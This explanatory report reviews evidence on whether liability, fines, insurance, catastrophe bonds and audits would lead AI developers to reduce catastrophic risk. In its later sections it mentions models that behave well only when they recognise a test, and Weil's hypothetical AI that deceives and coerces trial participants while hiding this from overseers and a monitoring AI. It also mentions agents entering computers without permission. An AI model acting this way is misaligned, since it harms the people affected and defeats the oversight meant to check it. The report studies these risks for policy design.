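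The study shows that making one party liable can weaken another's reason to take care. It deliberately excludes aircraft makers' decisions about new aircraft, so it isn't evidence that they build safer planes when nobody can sue them. If the AI developer in the payment-network example were liable for all the losses, the accounting firm would have less reason to restrict what its agent could access. But a pilot risks dying in a crash, whereas the firm would bear little of the loss from a payments failure. So if the law released the developer without making the firm liable, neither would have much reason to protect the shops and workers.

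Liability may also have made flying small aircraft more dangerous. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that small-aircraft makers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and estimates that this reduced sales of new aircraft by 90 percent. Owners kept flying older aircraft, and the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers turned to home-built planes, which are more dangerous.

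Nelson and Drews's explanation assumes that liability caused the collapse in sales, but the early 1980s also brought a recession and high interest rates. The mechanism is still plausible, and it resembles the one in Tsoy's model, where liability that a company cannot reduce makes its product less profitable. If AI developers passed large liability costs on to customers, some customers might keep an older, less safe model or switch to one from a company with no assets to lose.

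Suppliers sometimes respond to liability risk by refusing to sell. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied a sudden rise in the liability risk of American companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply compared with technologies that the change did not affect, but the polymer suppliers did not patent significantly less. A supplier that earns little from implants can avoid the risk by leaving that market, and the implant makers then lose a material they need.

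Galasso and Luo measured innovation, so their study cannot show whether patients became safer. The lost implants might have been harmful, life-saving or some of each. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a similar position to the polymer supplier. It could respond to liability by refusing to serve hospitals or payment networks, without spending more on safety. Withdrawal would reduce the risk in those places, but it would also remove whatever good the model would have done there.

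Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, matched lawsuits against leading medical-device companies with the new products those companies introduced. After a lawsuit, both the defendants and other companies selling the same type of device introduced fewer new products of that type, but they did not cut back on other types of device or on patenting. Companies therefore seem to notice lawsuits against their rivals, as employers noticed OSHA's press releases. They can do so only because device makers are sued fairly often, whereas AI developers have no comparable series of catastrophic cases to watch.

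### Oil spills under both kinds of penalty

Oil shipping is one of the few industries where penalties for conduct and penalties for harm can be studied together. The US Coast Guard inspects tankers for safety violations and penalises spills. *Agency Problems in Law Enforcement* (Gawande and Bohara, 2005) works out how a regulator should combine the two kinds of penalty, then examines what the Coast Guard achieved.

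Their theory starts from an equivalence between penalties for causing harm and penalties for risking it. Suppose storing chemicals in a substandard tank creates a 10 percent chance of a spill that does $10 million of harm. If the authorities always detect both the tank and the spill, a risk-neutral owner will respond in the same way to a $10 million charge after a spill as to a $1 million fine for using the tank. If inspectors find only half the substandard tanks, the fine for using one has to be $2 million to have the same effect.

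Damages for spills and fines for unsafe conduct are no longer interchangeable when the law limits liability. If a spill does $10 million of harm but the owner can owe at most $4 million, the owner doesn't pay for the other $6 million. If a bad tank has a 10 percent chance of causing that spill, a $600,000 fine for the tank makes up the difference. The fine has to be $1.2 million if inspectors find only half of the bad tanks. Gawande and Bohara therefore recommend charging damages up to the limit and adding fines for unsafe conduct to deter larger spills.

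The same formula works for a developer that cannot pay for all the harm it causes. For example, the developer with $20 billion to lose in a $100 billion disaster might skip a safety test, adding 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk. It ignores $80 billion of the harm, so the missing expected penalty is $80 million. If the regulator catches half of those who skip the test, the fine should be $160 million. The difficulty is that somebody would have to estimate how much skipping the test adds to the risk.

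After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which limited liability for spills. Congress feared that unlimited liability would discourage companies from shipping oil. The limits do not apply if the owner caused the spill through negligence or by deliberately breaking safety rules, so breaking a rule can also increase what the owner owes for the harm.

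The Coast Guard did not follow the recommended design. It imposed no fines for violations found during inspections, and usually just expected the owner to fix the problem before the next inspection. Its penalties for spills were mostly small. Most cases fell into a category with a maximum fine of $10,000, and from 1994 it could issue $100 tickets. Gawande and Bohara cite earlier work by Mark Cohen, who found that the Coast Guard punished small spills too heavily and spills above 5,000 gallons too lightly.

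They then analysed Coast Guard records for 1990 to 1998, with 1,711 yearly observations of tank ships and 36,963 of tank barges. More hours of inspection were not associated with fewer spills, but the number of violations predicted spills well. For tank ships, they estimate that a doubling of violations was associated with about 34 percent more oil spilled and 85 percent more spills.

The first result may understate the benefit of inspections, because inspectors may spend more time on dangerous ships. Gawande and Bohara tried to correct for this by using changes in the Coast Guard's budget, differences between regions and the type of inspection, though these may not remove the problem entirely. The result also concerns extra hours of inspection, which might achieve less than a first inspection. Most importantly, the Coast Guard didn't fine ships for what its inspections found, whereas California's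 safety inspectors could fine employers, and injuries fell after their visits. Together the two studies suggest that inspections need to be backed by penalties, although the industries differ in too many ways to be sure.

The study also cannot show which kind of penalty works better, because there were no fines for violations to compare with the penalties for spills. The share of ships with a spill fell from about 10 percent in 1990 to under 5 percent in 1998. But the Oil Pollution Act changed liability and led to more than 40 changes in Coast Guard rules at the same time, so nobody can attribute the fall to one or the other.

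The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* spill gives some idea of how quickly damages follow a sudden, visible disaster. Exxon settled with the federal and state governments for about $1 billion in 1991 and spent another $2 billion on cleanup. A jury awarded private claimants $5 billion in 1994, but that award was still under appeal in 2005. At the discount rate in the DuPont study, a payment 16 years away is worth less than a quarter of its face value.

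### Frequent harms and rare disasters

Most of this evidence concerns harms that happen often enough to count. A few hundred workplaces have enough injuries each year for researchers to detect a 9 percent reduction. An effect on rare disasters would be much harder to detect. Suppose half of all AI developers faced a new penalty that cut their yearly risk of disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data from each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With six developers in each half, collecting that data would take nearly 800 years.

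Rare disasters also give companies little to learn from. A paper mill can measure its discharge the day after it installs a filter. A developer trying to prevent a failure that has never happened might respond to a fine as strongly as the mill does, but spend the money on safety measures that don't work.

Precautions against common harms also don't always prevent rare ones. Marking slippery floors can reduce injuries in a factory without making an explosion less likely. The Coast Guard's experience is more encouraging, since violations did predict spills. But when Gawande and Bohara asked its staff how likely a ship with, say, 20 violations was to spill a million gallons, the answers varied widely.

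The liability studies leave an even larger gap, because none measured how much a company spent to prevent a disaster that had never happened. The closest evidence is the earlier finding that factories released more pollution after the *Bestfoods* ruling protected their parent companies, but it also concerned routine emissions. Overall, it is reasonable to expect AI developers to respond to well-enforced conduct penalties, but how much this would reduce the risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgment.

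| Study | Penalty or change | What the researchers measured | How often the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues | Random workplace inspections | Injuries (down 9 percent) and compensation costs (down 26 percent) | Often |
| Johnson | Press releases about fines | Compliance at other facilities (73 percent better) and injuries | Often |
| Shimshack and Ward | Fines for water pollution | Statewide violation rate (down two-thirds the next year) | Violations uncommon but recurring |
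| Blundell and colleagues | Escalating fines for air pollution | Simulated pollution damage (up 164 percent without escalation) | Continuously |
| *What works?* | Laws, punishments and regulation | Corporate offending in 58 studies (only regulation had a significant effect alone) | Varies by offence |
| Shapira and Zingales | Late and uncertain damages | One company's costs and benefits (polluting paid below a 19 percent chance of liability) | Continuous emissions, with disease years later |
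| Helland and Tabarrok | End of makers' liability for old aircraft | Accidents involving those aircraft (down 13.6 percent) | Regularly across the whole fleet |
| Nelson and Drews | Rising liability costs for aircraft makers | Accident rate from an ageing fleet (up 25 to 35 percent) | Regularly across the whole fleet |
| Galasso and Luo | Greater liability for polymer suppliers | Innovation in implants (a large fall) | Harm not measured |
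| Gawande and Bohara | Ship inspections without fines for violations | Oil spills (no fewer with more inspection hours) | Small spills fairly often, huge ones almost never |

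## Can insurance or bonds turn a rare penalty into a regular cost?

An insurer that covers a disaster charges a premium every year, including years when no disaster happens. Compulsory insurance could therefore make developers budget for a rare loss every year.

Take the developer with $20 billion to lose in a $100 billion disaster. With invented figures for the insurance, the arrangement would work like this:

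1. A law forbids the developer to run its most powerful systems unless it has insurance for the first $20 billion of harm.
2. The insurer inspects the developer's safeguards and puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 0.5 percent. Its expected payout is $100 million, so it charges that plus its costs and profit.
3. The developer pays in January and records the premium as an expense.
4. The developer improves its safeguards. The insurer checks them, lowers its estimate to 0.25 percent and takes about $50 million off the next premium.
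5. If the disaster happens anyway, the insurer pays the victims $20 billion, and they can claim the developer's own $20 billion as well.

A law requiring insurance is necessary because, in a disaster this large, the policy would protect only the victims, so the developer has little reason to buy it voluntarily. How much the insurance improves the developer's safety practices depends on the amount of cover and on how closely the premium follows the risk.

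| Insurance | Safety spending a year | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | $69 million | 0.5 percent |
| $20 billion of cover at a flat premium | $69 million | 0.5 percent |
| $20 billion of cover, with a premium that reflects half of any cut in risk | $110 million | 0.33 percent |
| $20 billion of cover, with a premium that reflects all of it | $139 million | 0.25 percent |
| $100 billion of cover, with a premium that reflects all of it | $230 million | 0.1 percent |

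(The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.)

The flat premium does not reduce spending on prevention here, but only because the disaster is so much larger than the cover. In a $20 billion accident with the same odds, an uninsured developer would pay for all the damage, so it would spend $69 million a year on prevention. With $20 billion of cover at a flat premium, it would lose nothing in the accident and spend nothing on prevention, and the risk would double to 1 percent. This effect, called moral hazard, is the main reason to doubt that insurance makes companies safer.

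### When does an insurer make its customers safer?

Trout weighs moral hazard against what he calls the regulatory effect, which is everything insurers do to reduce losses. Insurers inspect customers, adjust premiums, refuse bad risks, pay for safety research and make customers bear part of each loss. Insurance makes a company safer overall if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

To judge which effect is likely to be stronger, Trout first asks how far short of proper care the company would fall without insurance, because it could not pay for all the harm it caused, misjudges the risk or fears falling behind its rivals. If the company would take proper care anyway, an insurer has nothing to correct. He then asks how much of the shortfall an insurer would be able and willing to correct.

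This requires an insurer that can observe precautions, is willing to adjust premiums for them, and has its own money at stake. Big technology companies often own a "pure captive", an insurance company whose only customer is its parent. A developer that insured itself this way would be moving money between its own accounts based on its own opinion of the risk. Government compensation funds have a different weakness. The American fund for oil spills gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, and Trout expects funds of this kind to produce the worst moral hazard of all, because a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one.

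Trout's framework predicts only the direction of the effect, and he works at an AI insurance company. Two changes in American law provide more persuasive evidence because they let economists measure what happened to accidents.

### Leaking fuel tanks in Michigan

In 1988 federal regulators required the owners of underground fuel tanks, mostly petrol stations, to show that they could pay for leaks. Owners could buy private insurance or join a state fund. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds, and an owner typically paid $100 a tank each year regardless of the tank's age or condition. Fuel taxes covered most of the cost. When claims emptied Michigan's fund, the state closed it to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to insure privately. Illinois's fund also ran out of money, but the state raised its fuel tax and kept the fund open.

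In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared what happened next. Private insurers charged according to risk. In 2004, one large insurer's basic yearly price ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At those prices, an owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks a year early saved about $3,300, while bringing the work forward cost roughly $2,700.

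| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 2.42 |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 1.77 |

Michigan's leak rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years, that meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks and about $400 million less in cleanup costs. Roughly half of the difference came from stations that stayed open and half from the closure of leak-prone ones. Michigan did not have more closures than Illinois, but the stations that closed there had leaked more.

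Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve, and all three states faced a 1998 federal deadline for upgrading old tanks. Some of Michigan's extra progress might therefore have come without private insurance. Owners might also have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, though Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, because the fine for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before buying it. They wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

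Both groups of owners had some kind of insurance, so the study tests risk-based pricing rather than insurance itself. Its results support the difference between the flat and risk-sensitive rows in the table above. The risk was unusually easy to price, because insurers could get a tank's age and material from a form and knew that old steel tanks leak.

A companion paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), finds that small tank owners can escape fines for leaks by going bankrupt and tend to ignore rules that require precautions. Insurance might work better because an owner who must show a policy to stay in business has a harder time avoiding the cost.

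### Bonds for Texas oil producers

In June 2001, Texas passed a law that changed the rules for oil and gas companies that could walk away from their debts. Starting in March 2002, every producer had to post a bond or similar guarantee when it renewed its yearly licence. With a surety bond, the producer pays a premium, and the issuer pays the state if the producer fails to clean up. Because the issuer can then try to recover the money from the producer, a bond creates less moral hazard than ordinary insurance. According to *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019), issuers base premiums on a producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

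Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, finds that the small producers became much cleaner and produced less, and that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. The detailed estimates are in Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*:

- In the year the rule took effect, 28 percent of the smallest fifth of producers left the industry, compared with 17 percent the year before. Among the largest fifth the rate stayed at 7 percent.
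- Departing companies had been abandoning about 16 unplugged wells a month. That fell to about three.
- Violations of water protection rules fell by about 23 percent after the law passed.
- Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes from a well out of control, fell by about 69 percent relative to the number of working rigs. With neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison, the fall was 51 percent.

The figures for exits and abandoned wells are the most convincing, because both changed abruptly when the rule took effect for each company. Blowouts are closer to severe AI failures, but Boomhower could count them only for the whole state, so the data cannot show whether the newly bonded companies accounted for the decline.

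Large producers hardly reacted, presumably because they already expected to pay for their own damage. A bonding rule for AI would probably have the same uneven effect. It could drive a company with few assets that runs a dangerous open-weight model out of the market. It could also change little at a developer with over $200 billion in cash, unless the bond covered losses larger than the developer's cash.

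Companies may also find a way round such rules. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, a later study of the American oil and gas industry by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, shows that owners often sell wells that earn little, especially to companies with lower revenue. The wells go on producing similar amounts, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. A developer could likewise sell or license an ageing model to a smaller company, so a bonding rule would have to keep applying to the model after the transfer.

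### Premiums that follow a company's record

Workers' compensation insurers use experience rating, which rewards any precaution that prevents injuries, even one the insurer has never heard of. They compare an employer's recent claims with those expected from a typical employer of its size and trade. If they expected $1 million in claims and paid $1.3 million, they raise the premium, but by less than 30 percent because some of the excess was probably bad luck. A large employer's own record counts for more than a small one's, since luck evens out over many workers. Experience rating still doesn't prevent every avoidable injury, as the Californian inspections show.

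Experience rating, which bases premiums on past losses, fails when losses almost never occur. Suppose an insurer knows that a developer's yearly risk of disaster is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent and thinks the two equally likely. Its best estimate is 0.55 percent. After ten years without a disaster, the estimate falls only to 0.53 percent, and the premium falls by about 4 percent. A developer that was ten times safer than its rival would therefore get almost no discount for it. One disaster would raise the estimate from 0.55 percent to about 0.92 percent, but the higher premium would come too late to prevent that disaster.

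The insurer therefore has to estimate the risk from inspections and models of how a failure could unfold. Insurers already do this for hurricanes, terrorism and nuclear accidents. Trout concludes from their record that they price risks fairly well when they know what might go wrong and are unsure only of the odds. They did badly with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and with business closures during the coronavirus pandemic, which they had not properly considered. Trout notes that governments and markets did not foresee those losses either. Such oversights still limit what insurance can do for safety, because a developer gets no discount for preventing a failure its insurer has not thought of.

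### The yearly premium and the levy in nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents, combines a regular cost with a rare one. Each operator pays a yearly premium for a policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a specialist company with a monopoly on some of the required cover. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, every operator in the country must then pay a share of the excess.

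The premium is close to the arrangement in the worked example. The insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each premium by an "Engineering Rating Factor" based on what the inspectors find. Trout describes Price-Anderson's rates as essentially flat, which fits the levy better than the premium, unless the rating factor changes premiums very little.

The levy gives an operator much less reason to be careful. Suppose five AI developers had to share the $80 billion left over from a $100 billion disaster. Each would owe $16 billion no matter who had caused it, so the developer at fault would bear only a fifth of the excess, and being careful would not reduce what a developer owed after a rival's accident.

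Congress added the levy in 1975. In Trout's account, operators did not form an effective body to police one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when they also began paying premiums in advance to an insurer they owned together. He takes this as a sign that a shared bill after the event may not be enough to make rivals cooperate, which is a problem for Friedman's plan to make AI developers cover each other's disasters. But the accident itself is an obvious alternative explanation for why operators began to cooperate, and four years is a short time to judge the levy.

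### What can AI developers buy now?

Insurers will cover some of the ordinary claims against an AI developer, but very little of the losses from a catastrophe. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, January 2026) judged that conventional insurance might be enough for harms such as copyright infringement, but that cover for extreme AI disasters was unavailable. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this was still true in October, and OpenAI's reported cover of roughly $300 million would pay for only a small part of such a disaster.

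Trout expects that insurers left to themselves would refuse to cover catastrophic AI risks, exclude them from policies, or charge an annual premium of more than 10 percent of the cover, compared with the 0.05 to 0.5 percent typical of cyber insurance. He also saw signs that insurers were starting to remove AI risks from general business policies to sell that cover separately. Separate cover makes it clearer who is insured for what. But a developer pays no premium for an excluded disaster, so the policy gives it no reason to prevent one.

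### A bond for AI catastrophes

Investors might take the risk that insurers refuse. Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake losses to investors through catastrophe bonds, and AI Frontiers proposes the same for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay them a coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurred, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the damage.

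The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year. They would want a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, which covers that loss and adds four to six times as much for taking on a new risk that nobody can model well. Bonds for natural disasters have usually paid two to five times the expected loss. With a coupon of 10 to 14 percent, a developer paying $10 million a year would get $71 million to $100 million of cover. Five developers each paying that amount would get $350 million to $500 million in total.

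Even the higher total would cover only half a percent of the loss from a $100 billion disaster. The proposal presents it as a starting point and suggests that the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but that would still leave at least 95 percent of the loss uncovered.

The effect on safety depends on whether the coupon changes with the developer's risk. Under the proposal, part of it would, because each developer would pay a surcharge based on an independent index of its safety practices, though it is unclear how far such an index can be trusted. If a developer with $100 million of cover cut its expected loss from 2 percent to 1 percent a year, and the whole coupon also halved, it would save $5 million to $7 million a year. If the bond paid out only in a $100 billion disaster, the same improvement would save society an expected $1 billion a year.

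The high price lets a bond give a strong incentive without covering the whole harm, because each dollar taken off the investors' expected loss takes five to seven dollars off the coupon. About $14 billion to $20 billion of cover would be enough to give the developer the full $1 billion incentive to halve the risk. That cover would cost the developer $2 billion a year at the proposal's rates. The calculation assumes that investors can tell when the risk has really halved. The 2 percent is a guess, and the coupon changes in proportion to it.

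Developers may not want the bond at any of these prices. AI Frontiers suggests they might buy protection against large lawsuits, but a coupon five to seven times the expected payout is poor value for a company that could pay $100 million out of its cash. The proposal therefore also includes the option of requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of cover as a condition of a licence.

The contract must define a catastrophe, and each definition has a drawback. If investors pay only after a court awards damages, victims may wait for years. Investors could pay sooner if the trigger were a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but that event may not match the harm. Paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold avoids arguments over whose system was responsible, but it makes payment depend less on each developer's own conduct.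 AI Frontiers suggests setting the money aside after a measurable event and releasing it once a court has confirmed liability.

Investors would also tend to lose their money just as technology shares fell, which makes these bonds less attractive than hurricane bonds. Some might bet against technology shares to protect themselves. According to the proposal, a lack of buyers at a plausible price would be a warning that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But it might mean only that investors dislike risks they cannot estimate.

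### A narrow mandate and its critics

Trout argues that a badly designed law requiring insurance would achieve little. If the law covered thousands of companies, required each to carry only about $100 million of cover and allowed exclusions, insurers would sell standard policies cheaply and wait to learn the right price from claims. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers. Inspecting so many companies with small policies would cost more than it saved. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention.

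He would instead require a few leading developers to buy insurance that covers only catastrophes, with high limits and no exclusions for the worst cases. They could not use pure captives. He hopes this would lead to a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. A mutual could also give rival developers a lawful way to set common safety rules.

Several legal scholars doubt that insurers regulate well. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), point out that an insurer that helps a client become safer may lose the client to a competitor, which can offer a lower premium without having paid for the help. Insurers may also underprice risks to win business. Trout replies that a single insurer would keep the benefit of its own safety research, and that a developer required to stay insured could not drop its policy once the risk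 fell. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be effective.

A monopoly has its own dangers, one of which Trout acknowledges. Under negligence, courts often judge care by the industry's usual standards, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its payouts by keeping those standards low. A mutual might also undercharge its members, since the developers paying the premiums would set them. And if the only insurer misjudged a risk, it would misprice that risk for every developer.

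Cyber insurance is the most worrying precedent, because it covers another fast-changing technology. Insurers began with small policies full of exclusions and still mostly limit or exclude coverage of the largest attacks. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, 2025) finds, according to Trout's summary, that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who bury damaging information, which reduces clients' liability but increases the risk of harm. A liability insurer saves money whenever its client avoids paying damages, whether by preventing the harm or by winning the case.

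Trout proposes combining the mandate with clear, strict liability, which would give lawyers less to argue about and make preventing harm the better way to save money. That would help, but most places do not have strict liability for AI developers, and a mandate passed without it could repeat the experience of cyber insurance. He also concedes that insurers find it much harder to reduce losses from deliberate misuse, so his case is stronger for accidents such as the payment-network failure than for attacks such as using a model to build a weapon.

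Insurers might decline to sell the required cover, and the mandate would then work as a ban. Trout puts the upper limit of what commercial insurers can cover at around $20 billion, a fifth of the $100 billion disaster. After September 2001, and in the early years of nuclear power, insurers withheld cover until the government intervened. A government that wanted AI development to continue might likewise promise to cover the largest losses itself. Taxpayers would then bear those losses instead of the insurer, and the insurer would have less reason to check whether the developer was safe.

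## What can a penalty be tied to before anyone is harmed?

If an insurer, regulator or tax office charges a developer in a year without a disaster, it has to base the charge on something other than harm, such as test results, an audit or the developer's safety budget. The developer then has a reason to improve whatever the charge depends on, but that improvement may not make a disaster less likely.

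In the $100 billion example, a yearly charge equal to the expected harm leads the developer to spend about $230 million a year on safety. If the official who sets the charge notices only half of any reduction in risk, preventing a dollar of expected harm lowers the charge by only 50 cents. The developer then spends only about $161 million a year on safety and accepts twice the ideal risk. It also pays a charge of about $600 million a year, although the expected harm is $200 million a year.

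If the official underrates all precautions equally, doubling the rate corrects the error. The problem is harder if the official can see only some precautions. Suppose half of the original 1 percent risk comes from failures that a standard test covers, such as an agent entering computers it has no permission to use, and half from failures nobody has written a test for. The developer can reduce each half separately, and every $50 million it spends on one half removes about 63 percent of the risk remaining there. Ideally, it would spend about $115 million on each.

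| What the charge reflects | Safety spending a year | Yearly risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All of any reduction in risk | $230 million | 0.1 percent |
| Half of any reduction in risk | $161 million | 0.2 percent |
| Only the failures covered by the test | $115 million | 0.55 percent |
| Only the failures covered by the test, at double the rate | $150 million | 0.525 percent |

Doubling the rate no longer helps. The developer spends another $35 million a year on the failures the test covers, which prevents only $25 million of expected harm, and still spends nothing on the other failures.

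### When measurement makes things worse

Tying a penalty to a partial measure of safety can even increase the risk. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using a model in which an employee divides time and attention among tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Rewarding the measured tasks draws effort from the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores, for instance, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured work matters enough, the employer does better to pay a fixed wage, even when it can measure the other work perfectly.

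A developer faces the same problem if skilled safety staff are scarce. Suppose it spends $100 million on these staff, cannot quickly hire more, and splits their time evenly between the two kinds of failure. The yearly risk is then about 0.37 percent. If a new charge depends only on the standard test, the developer saves the most by moving everyone to the failures the test covers, which raises the risk to 0.57 percent.

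This result depends on the two kinds of work competing for the same people. Some safety work helps with both, such as building a monitoring system for the test that engineers later use to notice something unexpected. A regulator could also require the developer to keep a separate team for investigating odd results, which fits Holmström and Milgrom's advice to assign easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks to different jobs. Damages avoid the problem because the developer owes them whichever kind of failure caused the harm.

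### The candidates

| Basis for the penalty | Who can verify it | How closely it follows the true risk | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties to test and report | An inspector with access to the records | Loosely, since a completed test may be a poor one | Run the easiest test the rule allows |
| Audit findings | Outside auditors whom the developer lets in | Fairly closely, if the auditors are skilled and can look anywhere | Pick a lenient auditor or restrict what it sees |
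| Evaluation results | Any skilled tester with access to the model | Fairly closely for known dangers, hardly at all for others | Train the model to do well on similar tests |
| Safety spending | Accountants, with difficulty | Loosely | Relabel product work as safety work |
| Near misses | Usually only the developer's own staff | Closely, if they all came to light | Stop looking, or keep quiet |
| Smaller harms that share a cause with a catastrophe | Victims and courts | As closely as the same precautions prevent both | Prevent the small harm and leave the cause alone |

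Duties to test and report are the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish whether the developer did what the law required. California and New York both have reporting laws of this type, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. But under such duties, a developer gains nothing by testing more thoroughly than the law requires, and more thorough testing may reveal something it then has to report.

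A charge based on evaluation results would reward the developer for making the system safer, as well as for testing it. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes how testers might turn such results into an estimate of risk. For each way a system could cause a catastrophe, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that it would do it if capable. They would then multiply the two probabilities by the harm and add up the results. The total is a minimum estimate of the expected harm, because the testers will have missed some of the ways the system could cause a catastrophe.

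The second probability is much harder to estimate than the first. The *International AI Safety Report* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A system might therefore behave well only during tests, and its developer could get a lower charge without cheating or making anything safer. The proposed catastrophe bond whose coupon follows an index of safety practices would have the same weakness.

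Auditors can look beyond test scores by reading internal reports, asking engineers what worries them, and checking whether anyone acted on the last warning. But at present they need the developer's permission. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that independent testing organisations rely on the leading developers for voluntary access to their models, and so have strong reasons not to offend them. Former employees of those developers founded many of the organisations, and some of these founders probably still own shares in the companies they test. A law could guarantee access and forbid the shareholdings, but it would do less about friendships between auditors and developers' staff.

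### How should auditors be paid?

Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, model a scheme that pays auditors for the violations they find, and conclude that it fails. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which learn by copying whoever is doing well. An auditor can invest in good methods, which catch 60 percent of unsafe companies, or save the money and catch none. Investing leaves the auditor one unit worse off. The government can't tell good auditors from bad ones, but the companies can, and they decide how safe to be after seeing which kind they have.

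Suppose the government pays an auditor 1.2 units for each unsafe company it catches. Companies with a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches no one, earns no bounty, and loses the one unit it invested. Good auditors therefore give up, and the companies become unsafe again. A bigger bounty doesn't help, because good auditors never collect it.

Bova et al. recommend paying every auditor the 1.2 units and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. A good auditor whose client behaves safely then earns 0.2, while a bad auditor whose client takes advantage by behaving unsafely loses the payment and earns nothing. This makes good auditing more profitable, but not always. When companies behave safely whoever audits them, a bad auditor keeps all 1.2 units, so auditors grow careless and some companies become unsafe again. Bova et al. also find that putting a fifth of the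 money into bounties makes the scheme fail.

These results depend on the government eventually discovering what an auditor missed. It could not wait for severe AI accidents to reveal these misses, since even a careless developer will probably go years without one. It would have to send a second team to re-examine some of the systems that auditors had passed. The scheme also works less well in the model when there are only 10 AI companies, and the number at the frontier is closer to 10 than to 50. The model leaves out collusion, a serious omission when a developer could offer an auditor far more than the government pays.

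Fining auditors for a disaster they negligently failed to prevent would strengthen the scheme. Bova et al. point out that auditors gain much less than developers from a risky release, so a much smaller penalty could influence them. But if good auditors also risked a large fine for bad luck, they might refuse to audit AI systems at all.

### Damages for a disaster that almost happened

*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Weil, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. Weil's punitive damages would therefore charge a developer that causes a small disaster for the risk of a large one.

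In Weil's clinical-trial example, a developer asks an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its overseers and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug then injures 100 participants, who suffer $100,000 of harm each. Under his proposal, each would receive another $20 million for the catastrophe that the developer risked, which adds up to the $2 billion mentioned earlier.

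Plenty of AI accidents have nothing to do with catastrophe, so Weil attaches a condition. Punitive damages apply only if the precautions that would have prevented the actual harm would also have reduced the risk of the uninsurable one. He measures this with an elasticity. If precautions that halve the expected harm to participants also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives this formula for a plaintiff's punitive damages:

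S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected catastrophic harm. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's loss and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm that courts can compensate. E<sub>P</sub> is the elasticity for the plaintiff's injury and E<sub>A</sub> is the average elasticity for all such injuries.

Suppose one patient sues because the system deceived her and another because it misread a decimal point in his dose. They have equal losses and are the only victims. Precautions have an elasticity of 1 for deception and 0.2 for misread doses, so the average is 0.6. If N is $2 billion, the deceived patient receives about $1.67 billion and the other about $330 million. The developer therefore has five times as much reason to prevent deception as to prevent misread doses.

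Weil wants N to be the figure that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have reached before the release. Jurors should neither raise it because the system later failed nor lower it because the developer has since withdrawn the system. The evaluations described above would supply most of the evidence, so the award would not account for risks they miss.

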